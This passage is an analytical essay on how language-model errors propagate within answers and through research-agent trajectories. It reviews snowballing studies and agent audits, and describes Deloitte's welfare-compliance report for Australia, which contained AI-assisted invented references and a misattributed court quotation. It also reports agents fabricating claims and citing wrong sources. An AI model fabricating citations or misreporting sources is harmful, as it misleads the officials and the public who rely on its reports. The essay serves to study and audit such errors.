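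The effect they call weak is fairly close to Chakrabarti's, and the two papers disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data itself. In a series of this kind, the correlation is roughly the error rate after an error minus the error rate after a correct claim, and the relative risk is the ratio of those two rates. The difference is about 0.1 for GPT-4o and 0.2 for the three larger Qwen3 models. If 9% of GPT-4o's claims are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means an error rate of about 18% after an error and 8% after a correct claim. That is a relative risk of 2.2, higher than any of Chakrabarti's figures for mixed answers.

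Zhao and colleagues also planted errors. They altered the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing the date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest. The altered sentences were 83% accurate, and the originals 97%. The text that followed was 91.2% accurate after an altered sentence and 90.8% after an original one. So a small early error did not make GPT-4o's later text less accurate overall, which is evidence against self-conditioning in this setting. It is much weaker evidence about inherited errors, because little in an actor's biography depends on the date of birth. By contrast, three later claims in the bus report depend on the grid figure.

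### Errors at the beginning and end of an answer

Chakrabarti also measured how the error rate changes over an answer. The table gives straight-line fits for biographies written by the six Qwen3 models. Each end rate is calculated by adding the rise to the start rate.

| Qwen3 model | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Rise in percentage points | Rise relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
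| 0.6B | 90.4% | 93.1% | 2.7 | 3% |
| 1.7B | 82.5% | 89.6% | 7.1 | 9% |
| 4B | 56.6% | 80.9% | 24.3 | 43% |
| 8B | 40.6% | 58.3% | 17.7 | 44% |
| 14B | 21.7% | 36.9% | 15.2 | 70% |
| 32B | 20.3% | 42.6% | 22.3 | 110% |

Chakrabarti's statement that "bigger language models are less reliable" is based on the relative rise. In the paper's preferred estimate, which accounts for differences between answers, this rise is 6% for the 1.7B model and 230% (±79 points) for the 32B model.

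This ratio can grow even as errors become rarer, because it divides by the error rate at the start. The 0.6B model begins at 90%, so it has little room to get worse. The 32B model's error rate roughly doubles, from 20% to 43% by the last claim in a biography, but that is still well below the 0.6B model's 93%. From 4B upwards, the rise in percentage points shows no clear trend with model size.

The relative rise doesn't always grow with model size either. On the same biographies, it was 63% for the 7B OLMo model and 25% for the 32B one, and the second figure could be due to chance. The decline within an answer is better established. Chakrabarti found a statistically significant decline in 20 of 22 fits on two sets of prompts, and for 10 of 11 models on a third set, whose subjects came from real conversations with chatbots. But the biographies were short, averaging between 4.5 and 8.3 claims,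 about as many as the invented bus report.

Accuracy can decline over an answer for reasons other than snowballing. Zhao and colleagues suggest "facts exhaustion", in which a model starts with what it knows best and then needs less certain material to reach the requested length. GPT-4o's biographies were 94.5% accurate at about 100 words and 90.5% at about 500. It was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points less accurate when it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life than when it wrote 200 words about each of two parts. A section about the person's career stayed about 92.5% accurate whether the section before it was short or long, so the amount of preceding text made almost no difference.

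An earlier measurement also found little change with model size. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (*Know When To Stop*, 2024) looked for the point in each biography that best separated mostly correct claims from mostly incorrect ones. They averaged the share of supported claims before that point and the share of unsupported claims after it, so a score of 1 means every correct claim came before every incorrect one. Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.76, 0.77 and 0.78. Cutting the 70B model's biographies at the best point would have raised their accuracy from 45% to 82%, but left only about 10 of 44 claims.

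Facts exhaustion is a less natural explanation when the model is given the facts in a document. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models summarise documents, divided each summary into five equal parts, and scored from 0 to 1 how well the document supported the claims in each part. With the longest documents, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last, but Mistral 7B often scored lowest at the beginning. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered.

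Yang and colleagues also had Llama summarise sections of a document separately and then merge the summaries. This cut the gap between the last part and the average of the others from 10.3 points to 2.0. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports that errors also cluster late in image descriptions, and suggests that context, rather than length alone, is a likely cause.

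There is less evidence on larger models. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in three-turn conversations and asked for citations. Error rates rose from turn to turn on legal, medical and research questions but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues think the models were conditioning on their own mistakes, because some wrong references reappeared in later turns. In the research conversations without web search, 34 of GPT-5.2's 166 wrong first-turn references did so, as did 10 of Opus 4.5's 256.

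This is good evidence of repetition, but most of the wrong references never reappeared. The later questions may also have been harder, because another model wrote them after reading the conversation so far. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall in coding errors to the questions becoming narrower.

### Bias, risk and an attempt to interrupt the spread

To explain why errors cluster, Chakrabarti compares the writing model with a larger one, which the paper calls the oracle. For each token *x* that could come next, the disagreement is

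$$\delta(x)=\log p_{\text{model}}(x)-\log p_{\text{oracle}}(x).$$

It is positive when the writing model gives the token a higher probability than the oracle does. The average disagreement, weighted by the writing model's own probabilities, is the *bias*. The variance around that average is the *risk*. By a standard identity,

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]=\underbrace{(\mathbb{E}[\delta])^2}_{\text{bias squared}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\delta)}_{\text{risk}}.$$

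Suppose a model has written "the grid connection delivers" and only two tokens can follow: "2", or "an" as the start of "an unknown amount of power". The model gives them probabilities of 30% and 70%, and the oracle gives them 3% and 97%. The disagreement is 2.30 for "2" and −0.33 for "an". The average is 0.46, so the squared bias is 0.21, while the risk is 1.45. The two models are fairly close on average, but there is a 30% chance that the first picks "2", which is ten times less likely under the oracle, and everything that follows then has to fit it.

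In Chakrabarti's biographies, risk made up 31% of the total for the 1.7B model and 49% for the 14B model. Here too, the share grew even though both terms were smaller in the larger model.

Chakrabarti then tried to reduce the risk while a model was writing. The oracle ran alongside the model, and a controller intervened whenever the model gave unusually little probability to the oracle's most likely token. Each intervention lasted two tokens. The controller lowered the probability of options on which the two models disagreed extremely, whichever model rated them higher, and rebalanced the others to keep the average disagreement the same. The model then continued until the next intervention, and the verifier checked the claims.

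The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell in all six models Chakrabarti tested. The smallest relative drop was 35%, for OLMo-3 7B (from 60.6% to 39.4%), and the largest was 74%, for Llama 3.2 3B (from 45.7% to 11.9%). The answers stayed the same length and contained about as many claims. Increasing the risk instead did not help in the four models where Chakrabarti could test it.

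The true reductions are probably smaller than reported. Chakrabarti tested only about 20 answers for each of four models and chose the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results. The method also needs a stronger model (the oracle) throughout, so the paper presents the reductions as an upper limit rather than as ready for use. The strongest available model may have no suitable oracle. On one set of prompts, a quarter of the claims written by this study's oracle, Qwen3-32B, were unsupported.

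More importantly, the experiment doesn't isolate snowballing. The controller changed the probabilities for 16 to 48 of the roughly 256 tokens in an answer, so it could prevent errors directly wherever they were about to begin. It could have greatly reduced errors even if no error had influenced another.

A second version comes closer. The controller acted only between two neighbouring unsupported claims, and 21–60% of the second claims were then no longer unsupported. But Chakrabarti had chosen pairs in which both claims were unsupported, and any change to the text between them gives the model a fresh attempt at the second. For the 8B model, 33–39% of the second claims were no longer unsupported after the controller acted, but in that model's mixed answers, half of the claims that follow an unsupported one are supported anyway. Chakrabarti tested only reductions in risk in this version, without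 a random change of similar size for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the lower risk.

Random sampling can't be the whole explanation either. Chakrabarti repeated the pair measurements on 32 prompts with the models always choosing their most probable token, which removes the randomness from sampling. The relative risk was still between 1.43 and 2.14.

### Why a model's uncertainty is a poor guide to follow-on errors

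A detector that looks for uncertainty will tend to miss later claims if they have to fit an earlier guess. A model may be uncertain whether to write "2", but once "2 megawatts" is in the text, "40 buses can charge at once" follows almost automatically. Both claims are false, but only the first comes with much uncertainty. Chakrabarti explains the lower semantic-entropy readings on follow-on errors this way. The oracle's disagreement lasts a few tokens longer, but it doesn't appear in the writing model's own probabilities.

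Chakrabarti's method of calculating semantic entropy suggests another reason. For each claim, a small model sorted 25 answers to the same prompt into those that agreed with the claim, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. If ten agree, ten contradict and five have no bearing, the entropy is 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10. Now suppose a model invents a transformer and then names the firm that installed it. The other answers probably don't mention this transformer, so all 25 go into the third group and the entropy is zero. The detector would then miss the firm's name because it is an unusual detail, whether or not the model was confident about it.

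Chakrabarti compared the readings only among unsupported claims. If readings for supported claims also drop later in an answer, the detector might still distinguish them from unsupported claims, though it would need a lower threshold.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar drop within individual false passages. In answers from Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, simple uncertainty measures separated the first token of a false passage from ordinary text with an AUROC close to 0.8, but did little better than chance on later tokens. The typical passage was six to eight tokens long, so the result mostly applies within a single false statement rather than from one claim to the next.

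The paper goes too far in calling these errors "invisible to the model itself". Its argument covers only a model's output probabilities, and the model's internal activity contains more information. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested classifiers trained on that activity, using the prompts that Chakrabarti later used for the pairs of claims. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers scored 0.87–0.90 and semantic entropy scored 0.71. On Llama 3.3 70B, they scored 0.89–0.93 and 0.68. These scores combine first and follow-on errors, so the classifiers may still do worse on follow-on errors.

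Uncertainty-based detectors miss some errors even when there is no snowballing. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models short factual questions and picked out wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts. Semantic entropy scored 0.36–0.54 on these, versus 0.82–0.92 on wrong answers that varied. Larger models gave fewer varying wrong answers but about as many consistent ones.

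Tan and colleagues had a second model read the first model's answer and combined signals from the internal activity of both, which improved detection of consistent errors in every model they tested. The second model helped because different models tend to be consistently wrong about different things. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. An auditor who has only the finished report can't use the writing model's internal activity, but can still give the claims to a model from another family.

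## Inherited errors in the work of research agents and in a published report

A research agent can look things up, so it has more chances to catch a false figure than a model writing from memory does. But it also writes a lot of text before it starts the report, and any of that text can carry an error forward.

The agent plans, searches and summarises in a loop, and the plan and summary from each loop stay in its context and shape the next plan. Zhan and colleagues treat the final report as the last summary.

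Suppose the agent working on the bus report opens a page about the depot that doesn't mention the grid connection, but writes "the connection delivers 2 megawatts" in its notes. That note can steer its later searches away from the cost of a grid upgrade. A later summary may describe the depot as having plenty of power, and the report may then give the figure with a citation to the depot page. A reader who has only the report can discover that the page doesn't contain the figure, but can't tell that the agent planned half of its searches around the figure.

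### Six agents on questions that provoke errors

Zhan and colleagues audited whole trajectories from six research agents. Five were commercial (Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen, xAI's Grok, and agents from OpenAI and Perplexity), and one was an open-source agent from Salesforce. Each agent worked on the same 100 questions from a test set called DeepHalluBench.

The researchers chose questions that provoke errors. They ran two other agents on 322 questions from three existing collections and kept the 25 from each collection with the worst error scores. They made another 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in an answerable question so that it no longer had an answer. The error rates therefore describe hard questions rather than ordinary use.

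Logs of the commercial agents were unavailable or too expensive, so the researchers rebuilt the trajectories from the web pages that each agent shows its user. They used parsing programs and language models to sort the text into plans, searches and summaries, and people compared the result with the original pages. This method recovers only what a company chooses to display. Grok, for example, displays no plans, so the researchers couldn't check its planning.

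A language model then split the text into claims and planned actions. In the first round of checking, it compared each claim in the report with the documents cited for it, and each interim claim with everything the agent had retrieved. Claims that failed went to a second round. If a failed claim had a citation, the checker searched the other retrieved documents. If they supported the claim, the agent had cited the wrong source, and if they didn't, it had made the claim up. If the failed claim was an interim note, the checker checked whether it followed reasonably from earlier supported claims, so that ordinary reflection wouldn't count as invention.

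| Agent | Fabricated claims | Claims with the wrong source | Planned actions built on false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 1.14% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.58% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.21% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 1.76% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not measurable |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.92% |

The claim checker was 95.2% accurate on a standard set of claims about Wikipedia and 87.3% accurate on a set of scientific claims. It was instructed to accept a claim in unclear cases, so the true fabrication rates may be somewhat higher.

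### How the links between errors were inferred

Finding a false claim is easier than showing that something else depends on it. Zhan and colleagues used different methods for planned actions and for claims.

For each planned action, a language model was given the user's question, the earlier actions and a selection of relevant earlier claims. It judged whether the action was reasonable and named the earlier claim, if any, that the action built on. A reasonable action built on a false claim counted as propagation. The model could name only one claim per action, so it could miss a false claim if the action also built on a true one. The paper also describes the selection as coming from a store of *supported* claims, so it is unclear how false claims could be included. If few were, the percentages in the last column are too low.

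To link false claims, the researchers used a model trained to judge entailment, meaning whether one sentence guarantees the truth of another. They drew an arrow between two false claims if the earlier one entailed the later one. This method is better at finding repetition than reasoning. "The connection delivers 2 megawatts" entails "the depot has a 2-megawatt connection", but it doesn't entail "40 buses can charge at once" unless one also knows the charger's size. The method would probably draw an arrow to the restatement and miss claim 3, which causes the harm.

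Other work on agents has the same difficulty. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) estimates propagation from errors that occur at neighbouring stages, and concedes that these may only coincide. In *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model labels each step of a failed run as, for example, the origin of an error, a step that passed it on, or an error the agent later corrected.

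Zhan and colleagues also had two annotators check 20 other trajectories, and revised their prompts until only about 4% of the items had discrepancies, all minor. That rate is good for such a complicated procedure. But the share of actions built on false content is even smaller, below 2%, so a few systematic misjudgements could change it a lot.

### Rare propagation, early sources

The audit found that between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions were based on earlier false content, which Zhan and colleagues call "relatively rare". Yet they also describe a "domino effect": for Gemini and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that led to others arose in the first third of the trajectory.

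The percentages have different denominators. The first is a share of all planned actions. The trajectories in the human check averaged about 155 actions, so 0.2% is about one action in every three trajectories, and 1.8% is nearly three actions per trajectory. The 57% is a share of the errors that had followers, so it indicates when the sources of spread occur but not how common they are. It also includes links from one claim to another, which the first figure leaves out.

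The 57% is less striking than it sounds, because a source has to come before whatever follows from it. Suppose two linked errors fall at random points in a trajectory. The earlier one is in the first third unless both fall in the remaining two thirds, so the probability is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2=\tfrac{5}{9}\approx 56\%.$$

A figure near 57% is about what one would expect if early errors were no more likely than late ones to spread to any given later step. But real errors aren't spread evenly, and "over 57%" covers two agents, one of which may be well above it. Either way, an auditor looking for the source of a chain of errors should start near the beginning.

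The Salesforce agent had fewer early sources, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third. The comparison covers only these three agents because the others didn't display enough of their interim work.

An error can do much harm even when it affects a low share of the agent's actions. The share leaves out searches that the agent never makes, such as the one for the grid upgrade. A single misdirected search can also determine a whole report's conclusions, even if fifty harmless searches lower the percentage.

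On questions with a single correct answer, the commercial agents often invented an answer even when the checker had found no errors in the trajectory leading up to it. Tracing chains wouldn't help in these cases, because the mistake first appears in the final answer.

### Why early material gets more use

The agents also made more use of what they found early. Zhan and colleagues found that the number of retrieved passages supporting a claim fell steeply in the later stages. The agents tended to neglect relevant material more in those stages, even when their searches returned more relevant documents. The researchers call this an "anchor effect" and suggest that an agent settles on its first findings and stops paying attention to better ones.

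This fits the experiment on search agents in which moving a misleading document to the front made its wrong answer more common. But part of the pattern may come from the counting, because a passage found in the second loop can support claims in every later loop, while one found in the last loop can support only the report.

The preference remained when the researchers replaced the Salesforce agent's underlying model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5. In a test on 20 questions, the agent's use of early material went from 38.9% to 39.4%. If these are shares of all the material used, they are not far above the 33% that an even spread would give.

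Agents also tended to ignore information that appeared in few passages. Among the most relevant groups of similar passages, they ignored 83.6% of the small groups and 74.4% of the large ones. The counting method again affects the comparison, because a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it. If every passage had a 10% chance of being used, an agent would ignore 90% of single passages and 73% of groups of three, even with no preference for repeated information.

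Whatever the cause, an agent could retrieve a document like the electricity company's letter and then not use it. The letter is a single source, and an agent that already believes the 2-megawatt figure would find it late, if at all.

### When the dependencies are known in advance

In *AvalancheBench*, Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid much of the guesswork about which answers depend on others. They invented three companies, wrote down the facts about each, and generated the customer reviews, advertisements, support tickets and tables that those facts would produce. An agent receives a company's data with a list of questions, 58 in total across the three companies, and answers all of that company's questions in one report. Because the researchers know how to reach each correct answer, they also know which earlier answers it builds on.

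Three language models graded each answer at 0, 1, 2 or 5 points, and the median was its final grade. The detailed analysis covers four combinations of a model (GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 4.8) and agent software, with three runs each. These runs produced 696 answers, of which 252 got less than full marks.

| Kind of failure | Share of failed answers | Share of lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: inherited nothing and passed nothing on | 59.9% | 57.8% |
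| Root: inherited nothing, but another answer failed by reusing it | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| Inherited from an answer it properly depends on | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Reused an answer it had no reason to depend on | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Each root failure led to about two further failed answers on average, and these inherited failures accounted for about twice as many lost points as the roots. About 66 of the 696 answers, or nearly one in ten, were inherited failures in the strict sense. This is far more than the 0.2–1.8% in DeepHalluBench, but the figures are for whole answers here and planned actions there, and the researchers deliberately built dependencies into this task.

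In one run, Claude Code with Opus had to group a travel agency's advertisements by what the pictures showed. It looked at a single image, wrote a list of twelve generic labels, and sorted the other advertisements under them. This grouping recovered at most four of the six real groups. Four later answers, about audiences, budgets and creative strategy, used this grouping and also failed.

Counting mistakes can mislead. On the travel task, Snowflake's agent CoCo and OpenAI's Codex ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. CoCo lost 30% of the available points, all to independent failures. Codex lost fewer points to independent failures (23%) but more overall (41%), because some of its errors spread. Codex had sorted the images into a fixed list of labels, while CoCo had described each image first and worked out the groups from the descriptions.

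The errors that spread also differed in kind from those that did not. Misreading the question accounted for 63% of the points lost to independent failures, and usually spoiled only one answer. Among root errors, 61% of the lost points came from poor handling of text and images, such as matching keywords where the agent needed to understand a document. An auditor with limited time could therefore first check how an agent sorted and labelled its material, because much of the agent's other work depends on the result.

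On the travel and customer-support tasks, between 29% and 64% of the answers that should have built on a root's result failed because of it, depending on the agent. Kłeczek and colleagues give two reasons why the rest didn't. Sometimes the later answer didn't need the part that was wrong. Several runs listed four customer problems without approved documentation when there were only two, but a later question asked about workarounds for the two real ones, and those answers got full marks. In other cases the agent didn't reuse the result. One run divided the travel agency's visitors into groups that were too broad, then built better groups from scratch for three later questions and got all three right.

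An arrow in a dependency graph therefore marks a claim to recheck, since a claim downstream of an error may still be true. Errors can even shrink as text passes from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that an error score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 along a chain of three agents, though accuracy also fell slightly.

Even when the dependencies are known, someone still has to judge from an agent's record whether a wrong answer came from an earlier one. Kłeczek and colleagues also didn't correct the root errors and rerun the agents, so some of the inherited failures might have happened anyway.

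### A government report with invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review its Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that suspends the welfare payments of jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. The most serious finding, according to the national welfare organisation ACOSS in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025), was that the review could not provide assurance that the system operates lawfully.

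On 22 August, a journalist told the department that the report cited works that don't exist. The same day, Deloitte replied that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only", according to letters that DEWR (2025) released under freedom-of-information law. Five days later, the journalist raised a problem in the text itself. The report quoted a federal judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the order contained neither the quotation nor those paragraphs.

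Deloitte sent a revised version on 26 September. The revision removed a dozen references to two nonexistent works by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, according to the press report *Deloitte AI report* (2025). In further letters released by DEWR (2025), Deloitte says it corrected footnotes and the reference list, revised the summary of the court case, edited the text for clarity, and disclosed that it had used a generative AI tool in the technical work. It also says these updates do not "impact, affect or change the findings and recommendations".

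The public explanation on DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), at first mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" but not the court case. DEWR replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", without listing them on the page.

It is uncertain how far AI was responsible for these errors. According to the department's letter of 8 September, Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and had confirmed that the tools probably contributed to the errors. *Deloitte AI report* cites a source who said an internal review had blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI. In an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

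If a tool added citations to text that people had already written, the report's claims weren't based on the invented books, whereas the later claims in the bus report came from the grid figure. Removing an invented book would then leave a claim unsupported but wouldn't make it false, so Deloitte's statement could be true. Deloitte examined the system itself, and its findings about poor documentation and system defects may well rest on that examination rather than on the cited books. Only a few footnotes cite records of that examination, such as interviews or internal documents.

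The first round of corrections is less reassuring. The August letter lists six footnotes that cite one invented book, at pages ranging from 45 to 125, and replaces all six citations with the same real book chapter, without page numbers. It replaces an invented article about choice and responsibility in social security with a real one about the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office, along with a second work on regulation. The new sources exist, but someone would have to read them to know whether they support the sentences that cited the invented ones.

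DEWR also checked each footnote and found several more works that it couldn't locate. Its spreadsheet has columns for the page, citation, verdict, notes and a link, but none for the sentence the footnote is attached to. The check could show that a source was real and correctly described, but not that it backed the claim.

In one place, the letters connect a doubtful source to a recommendation. On page 35, the report recommends an overarching strategy for developing and managing the system, and cites an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under a wrong title. The media enquiry claimed that Carney's article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality" and so conflicts with Deloitte's use of it. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic" and replied that a more modular system would make it easier to treat people individually. Readers can check the article themselves. But even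 if Carney doesn't support the recommendation, the defects that Deloitte found in the system might be enough to justify the recommendation on their own.

To test Deloitte's statement, a reader would need to compare the July and September versions. For each source that was removed or changed, the reader would have to find the sentence it supported, check whether anything else supports that sentence, and trace the findings and recommendations that use it. The court case deserves the most attention because the review's conclusion about lawfulness may have relied on what the judge supposedly said. Readers cannot check some of the remaining support because the interview records are not public.

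Deloitte prepared a copy with the revisions marked and emailed it to the department on 26 September under the subject line "Not for distribution". That copy would show only which words had changed, so the reader would still have to work out which recommendations depended on them.

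## Charting a body of evidence: Wigmore's method from the law of proof

To find out which of Deloitte's recommendations depended on an invented source, a reader would have to list the review's claims with the support for each one underneath. Lawyers preparing for a trial face a similar task, because they have witnesses, documents and objects, some of which support or undercut others, and they need a single verdict at the end. In 1913, the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for drawing such evidence as a chart.

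### The problem Wigmore set out to solve

Wigmore thought that lawyers had detailed rules about which evidence a court may hear, but very little on what that evidence proves. Logicians had rules for single inferences but no system for large numbers of them, and nobody can keep hundreds in mind at once.

Wigmore wanted people to be able to state why a body of evidence persuades them, and to know whether they would have reached another conclusion "if some part of that total mass of evidence had been different". *The Logic of Forensic Proof* (2014), Roberts and Aitken's guide for lawyers and forensic scientists, quotes this passage. Anyone auditing the bus report similarly needs to know what would be left of claim 8 if claim 1 were different.

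Hardly anyone took up the method, but the legal scholar William Twining and a few others revived it in the 1980s. In 1991 Twining and Terence Anderson, a former trial lawyer, published a textbook based on it. David Schum, who had worked on engineering and intelligence analysis, joined them for the 2005 edition. Some law schools now teach the method, but Roberts and Aitken say that few practising lawyers, if any, have adopted it.

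### Shapes, arrows and a numbered list

A chart comes with a key list, which states each proposition once and gives it a number. The drawing contains only the numbers, each inside a shape. Goodwin (2000), in *Wigmore's Chart Method*, explains the marks, of which these are the main ones:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Square | Testimony: a witness said this in court |
| Circle | Circumstance: any other fact that someone offers for belief |
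| Upward arrow | Leads from a reason to what it supports |
| Triangle on the left | Explanation: a reason why a fact may prove less than it seems to |
| Triangle on the right | Corroboration: a reason to reject such an explanation |
| Dot, question mark or small circle inside a shape | The chart-maker believes, doubts or disbelieves the proposition |

One of Wigmore's own charts covers a 1901 murder case in which Umilian was accused of killing Jedrusik. Jedrusik had falsely accused Umilian of planning to marry a second wife, which almost stopped the wedding. In the branch on motive, an arrow leads from this accusation up to Umilian's desire for revenge. A triangle on the left stands for the explanation that the wedding went ahead, so his anger should have faded, and a triangle on the right stands for the reply that the two men still met every day, so he must have stayed resentful. Squares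 at the bottom represent witnesses' testimony about these events.

Wigmore's full set of symbols is much larger, and it puts many people off. Roberts and Aitken drop all 22 of his symbols for the strength of evidence and estimate that about ten symbols are enough for most work. They also mark the points where a line of reasoning may properly stop: evidence presented in court, a fact that the court accepts without proof, a common-sense generalisation (G), or an explicit assumption (A).

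### The bus-depot report as a chart

Roberts and Aitken take the modern procedure from the textbook by Anderson, Schum and Twining. It has seven steps: clarify the standpoint, state the ultimate proposition, state the propositions directly beneath it, outline the main theories of the case, record the data, draw the chart with its key list, and revise the result.

The standpoint covers who is making the chart, at what stage, with what material and for what purpose. Suppose a city official has the finished bus report and its sources, and has to advise the council on whether to act on the report.

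The ultimate proposition is what the evidence must prove in the end. Its wording matters because "A murdered V" and "the admissible evidence proves that A murdered V" need different evidence. For the bus report, the official uses claim 8 as written, that the city should replace the fleet next year, which is much harder to prove than "electric buses are a good idea."

A murder charge has a standard set of propositions directly beneath it: V is dead, A caused the death, A did so intentionally, and A had no lawful excuse. Each is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Schum (1999), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, calls this an "inferential luxury" that he has not found outside the law. No statute lists what a city must establish before it buys buses, so the official has to draw up the list. The propositions on it might be that the depot can charge the fleet, that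 the city can pay for the buses and anything they require, that the buses can arrive by next year, and that the benefits justify the cost.

A theory of the case is a short statement of how the parts of an argument connect. The report's theory is that the depot already has enough power, so the city can have cheaper and quieter buses straight away. The strongest rival theory is that the connection is too small, so the city would first have to pay for an upgrade. *The chart method* (2009), a chapter in the online edition of the textbook, advises building the best possible argument on both sides and relating them in one structure. The theories also help the official decide which details to record.

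Recording the data means writing down single propositions with numbers. The eight claims can keep theirs, and the official adds six entries:

- a, b, c, d: the sources cited for claims 2, 4, 6 and 7.
- G1: A depot that can charge as many buses at once as it owns can charge them all in one night.
- G2: A city should replace its buses as soon as it can charge ones that are cheaper to run and that residents prefer.

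In the chart below, round brackets stand for circles and square brackets for squares. Wigmore reserved squares for testimony, but a report has no witnesses, so squares here mark cited sources.

```
                      (8)
                       ^
          +---------+--+----+-------+
          |         |       |       |
         (5)       (6)     (7)      G2
          ^         ^       ^
    +-----+-----+  [c]     [d]
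    |     |     |
   (3)   (4)    G1
    ^     ^
 +--+--+ [b]
 |     |
(1)   (2)
       ^
      [a]
```

Finally, the official reads the chart downwards with "because" and upwards with "therefore", and rewrites any step that sounds wrong. This revision often leads to new propositions and another drawing.

### What the chart exposes

The quickest test is to look at the bottom of each branch. Goodwin describes checking whether each of the lowest shapes is a square or has another mark that makes it an acceptable starting point. Claims 2, 4, 6 and 7 pass because each has a source beneath it, but claim 1 has nothing beneath it. Roberts and Aitken describe an unsupported inference like this as "floating in mid-air".

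The dependency graph of the same report also had claim 1 at the edge, but it looked the same as the four claims with sources. The graph left out G1 and G2 because the report never states them. Roberts and Aitken observe that such generalisations often seem much less convincing once written out.

G1 is a good example. Thirty-eight buses on 50-kilowatt chargers draw 1,900 kilowatts, so even if the connection did deliver 2,000, only 100 would be left for the depot's lighting, heating and workshop. G1 also depends on every bus being in the depot long enough to charge, which may not be true if the city runs night services. Claim 5 could therefore be false even if claim 1 were true, and checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal this.

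G2 is even weaker because it leaves out the price of the new buses and the number of years left in the old ones. The official's list of what claim 8 needs makes the gap obvious, because the report contains no claim about whether the city can pay or when the buses could arrive.

The chart shows where support is missing, but someone still has to ring the electricity company to find out that 2 megawatts is wrong and the true figure is 0.5. The number of arrows beneath a claim also doesn't measure the strength of its support because, as Roberts and Aitken put it, a single reliable eyewitness will often defeat five dubious alibis.

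### Evidence about other evidence

If the model had attached a footnote to claim 1, the chart would have a square beneath the claim. The claim would then pass the quick test, even if the cited page were 15 years old or didn't mention the grid connection.

Schum calls evidence *directly relevant* if a chain of reasoning leads from it to one of the propositions beneath the ultimate one. Evidence about other evidence is *ancillary*, and it strengthens or weakens a link in such a chain.

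The example comes from the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted in 1921 of murdering a payroll guard. A factory worker named Pelser testified that he had looked out of a window and seen Sacco at the scene. Another worker testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. Pelser's position in the factory has no direct bearing on who killed the guard, but he could not have seen the street from under a bench. On the chart, the line from the workbench testimony therefore points at the arrow that leads up from Pelser's testimony, rather than at a proposition.

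Schum and the statistician Jay Kadane charted 395 items of evidence from this case, including material that came to light after the trial. They classed 164 as directly relevant and 231 as ancillary, so more than half of the items were evidence about other evidence.

*A comparison of graphical methods* (2024), which charts the evidence on the murder of the student Meredith Kercher, lists what a chart should show about a witness's statement: whether the witness is generally truthful, whether the witness was in a position to know, and whether other evidence supports or contradicts the statement. The same questions apply to a source in a model's report, but the auditor must also ask whether the model reported the source correctly. If the model was a research agent, its trajectory may contain the page it read.

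When the Australian department checked Deloitte's footnotes, it left out the sentences they supported. The check produced mostly what Schum calls ancillary evidence, meaning evidence about the links in an argument, but the department did not record which links the evidence was about.

### How much strength a fact loses on the way

Reasoning from a source to a fact, and from that fact to a conclusion, takes at least two steps. Wigmore called such inferences "catenate", and Schum and Martin call them "cascaded" in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* (1982). Schum and Martin measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither side.

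Suppose the hypothesis *H* is that the depot can charge the whole fleet overnight, and the fact *E* is that it has a new transformer. Say 80% of depots with enough capacity have a new transformer, and 20% of the others do. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the official started at even odds, knowing for certain that the depot has a new transformer would raise the probability of *H* to 80%.

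But the official has only a magazine article that mentions a new transformer. Suppose magazines of this kind report one 90% of the time when it exists and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Call these rates *h* and *f*. The article could be a correct report or a false alarm, so both possibilities go into the ratio:

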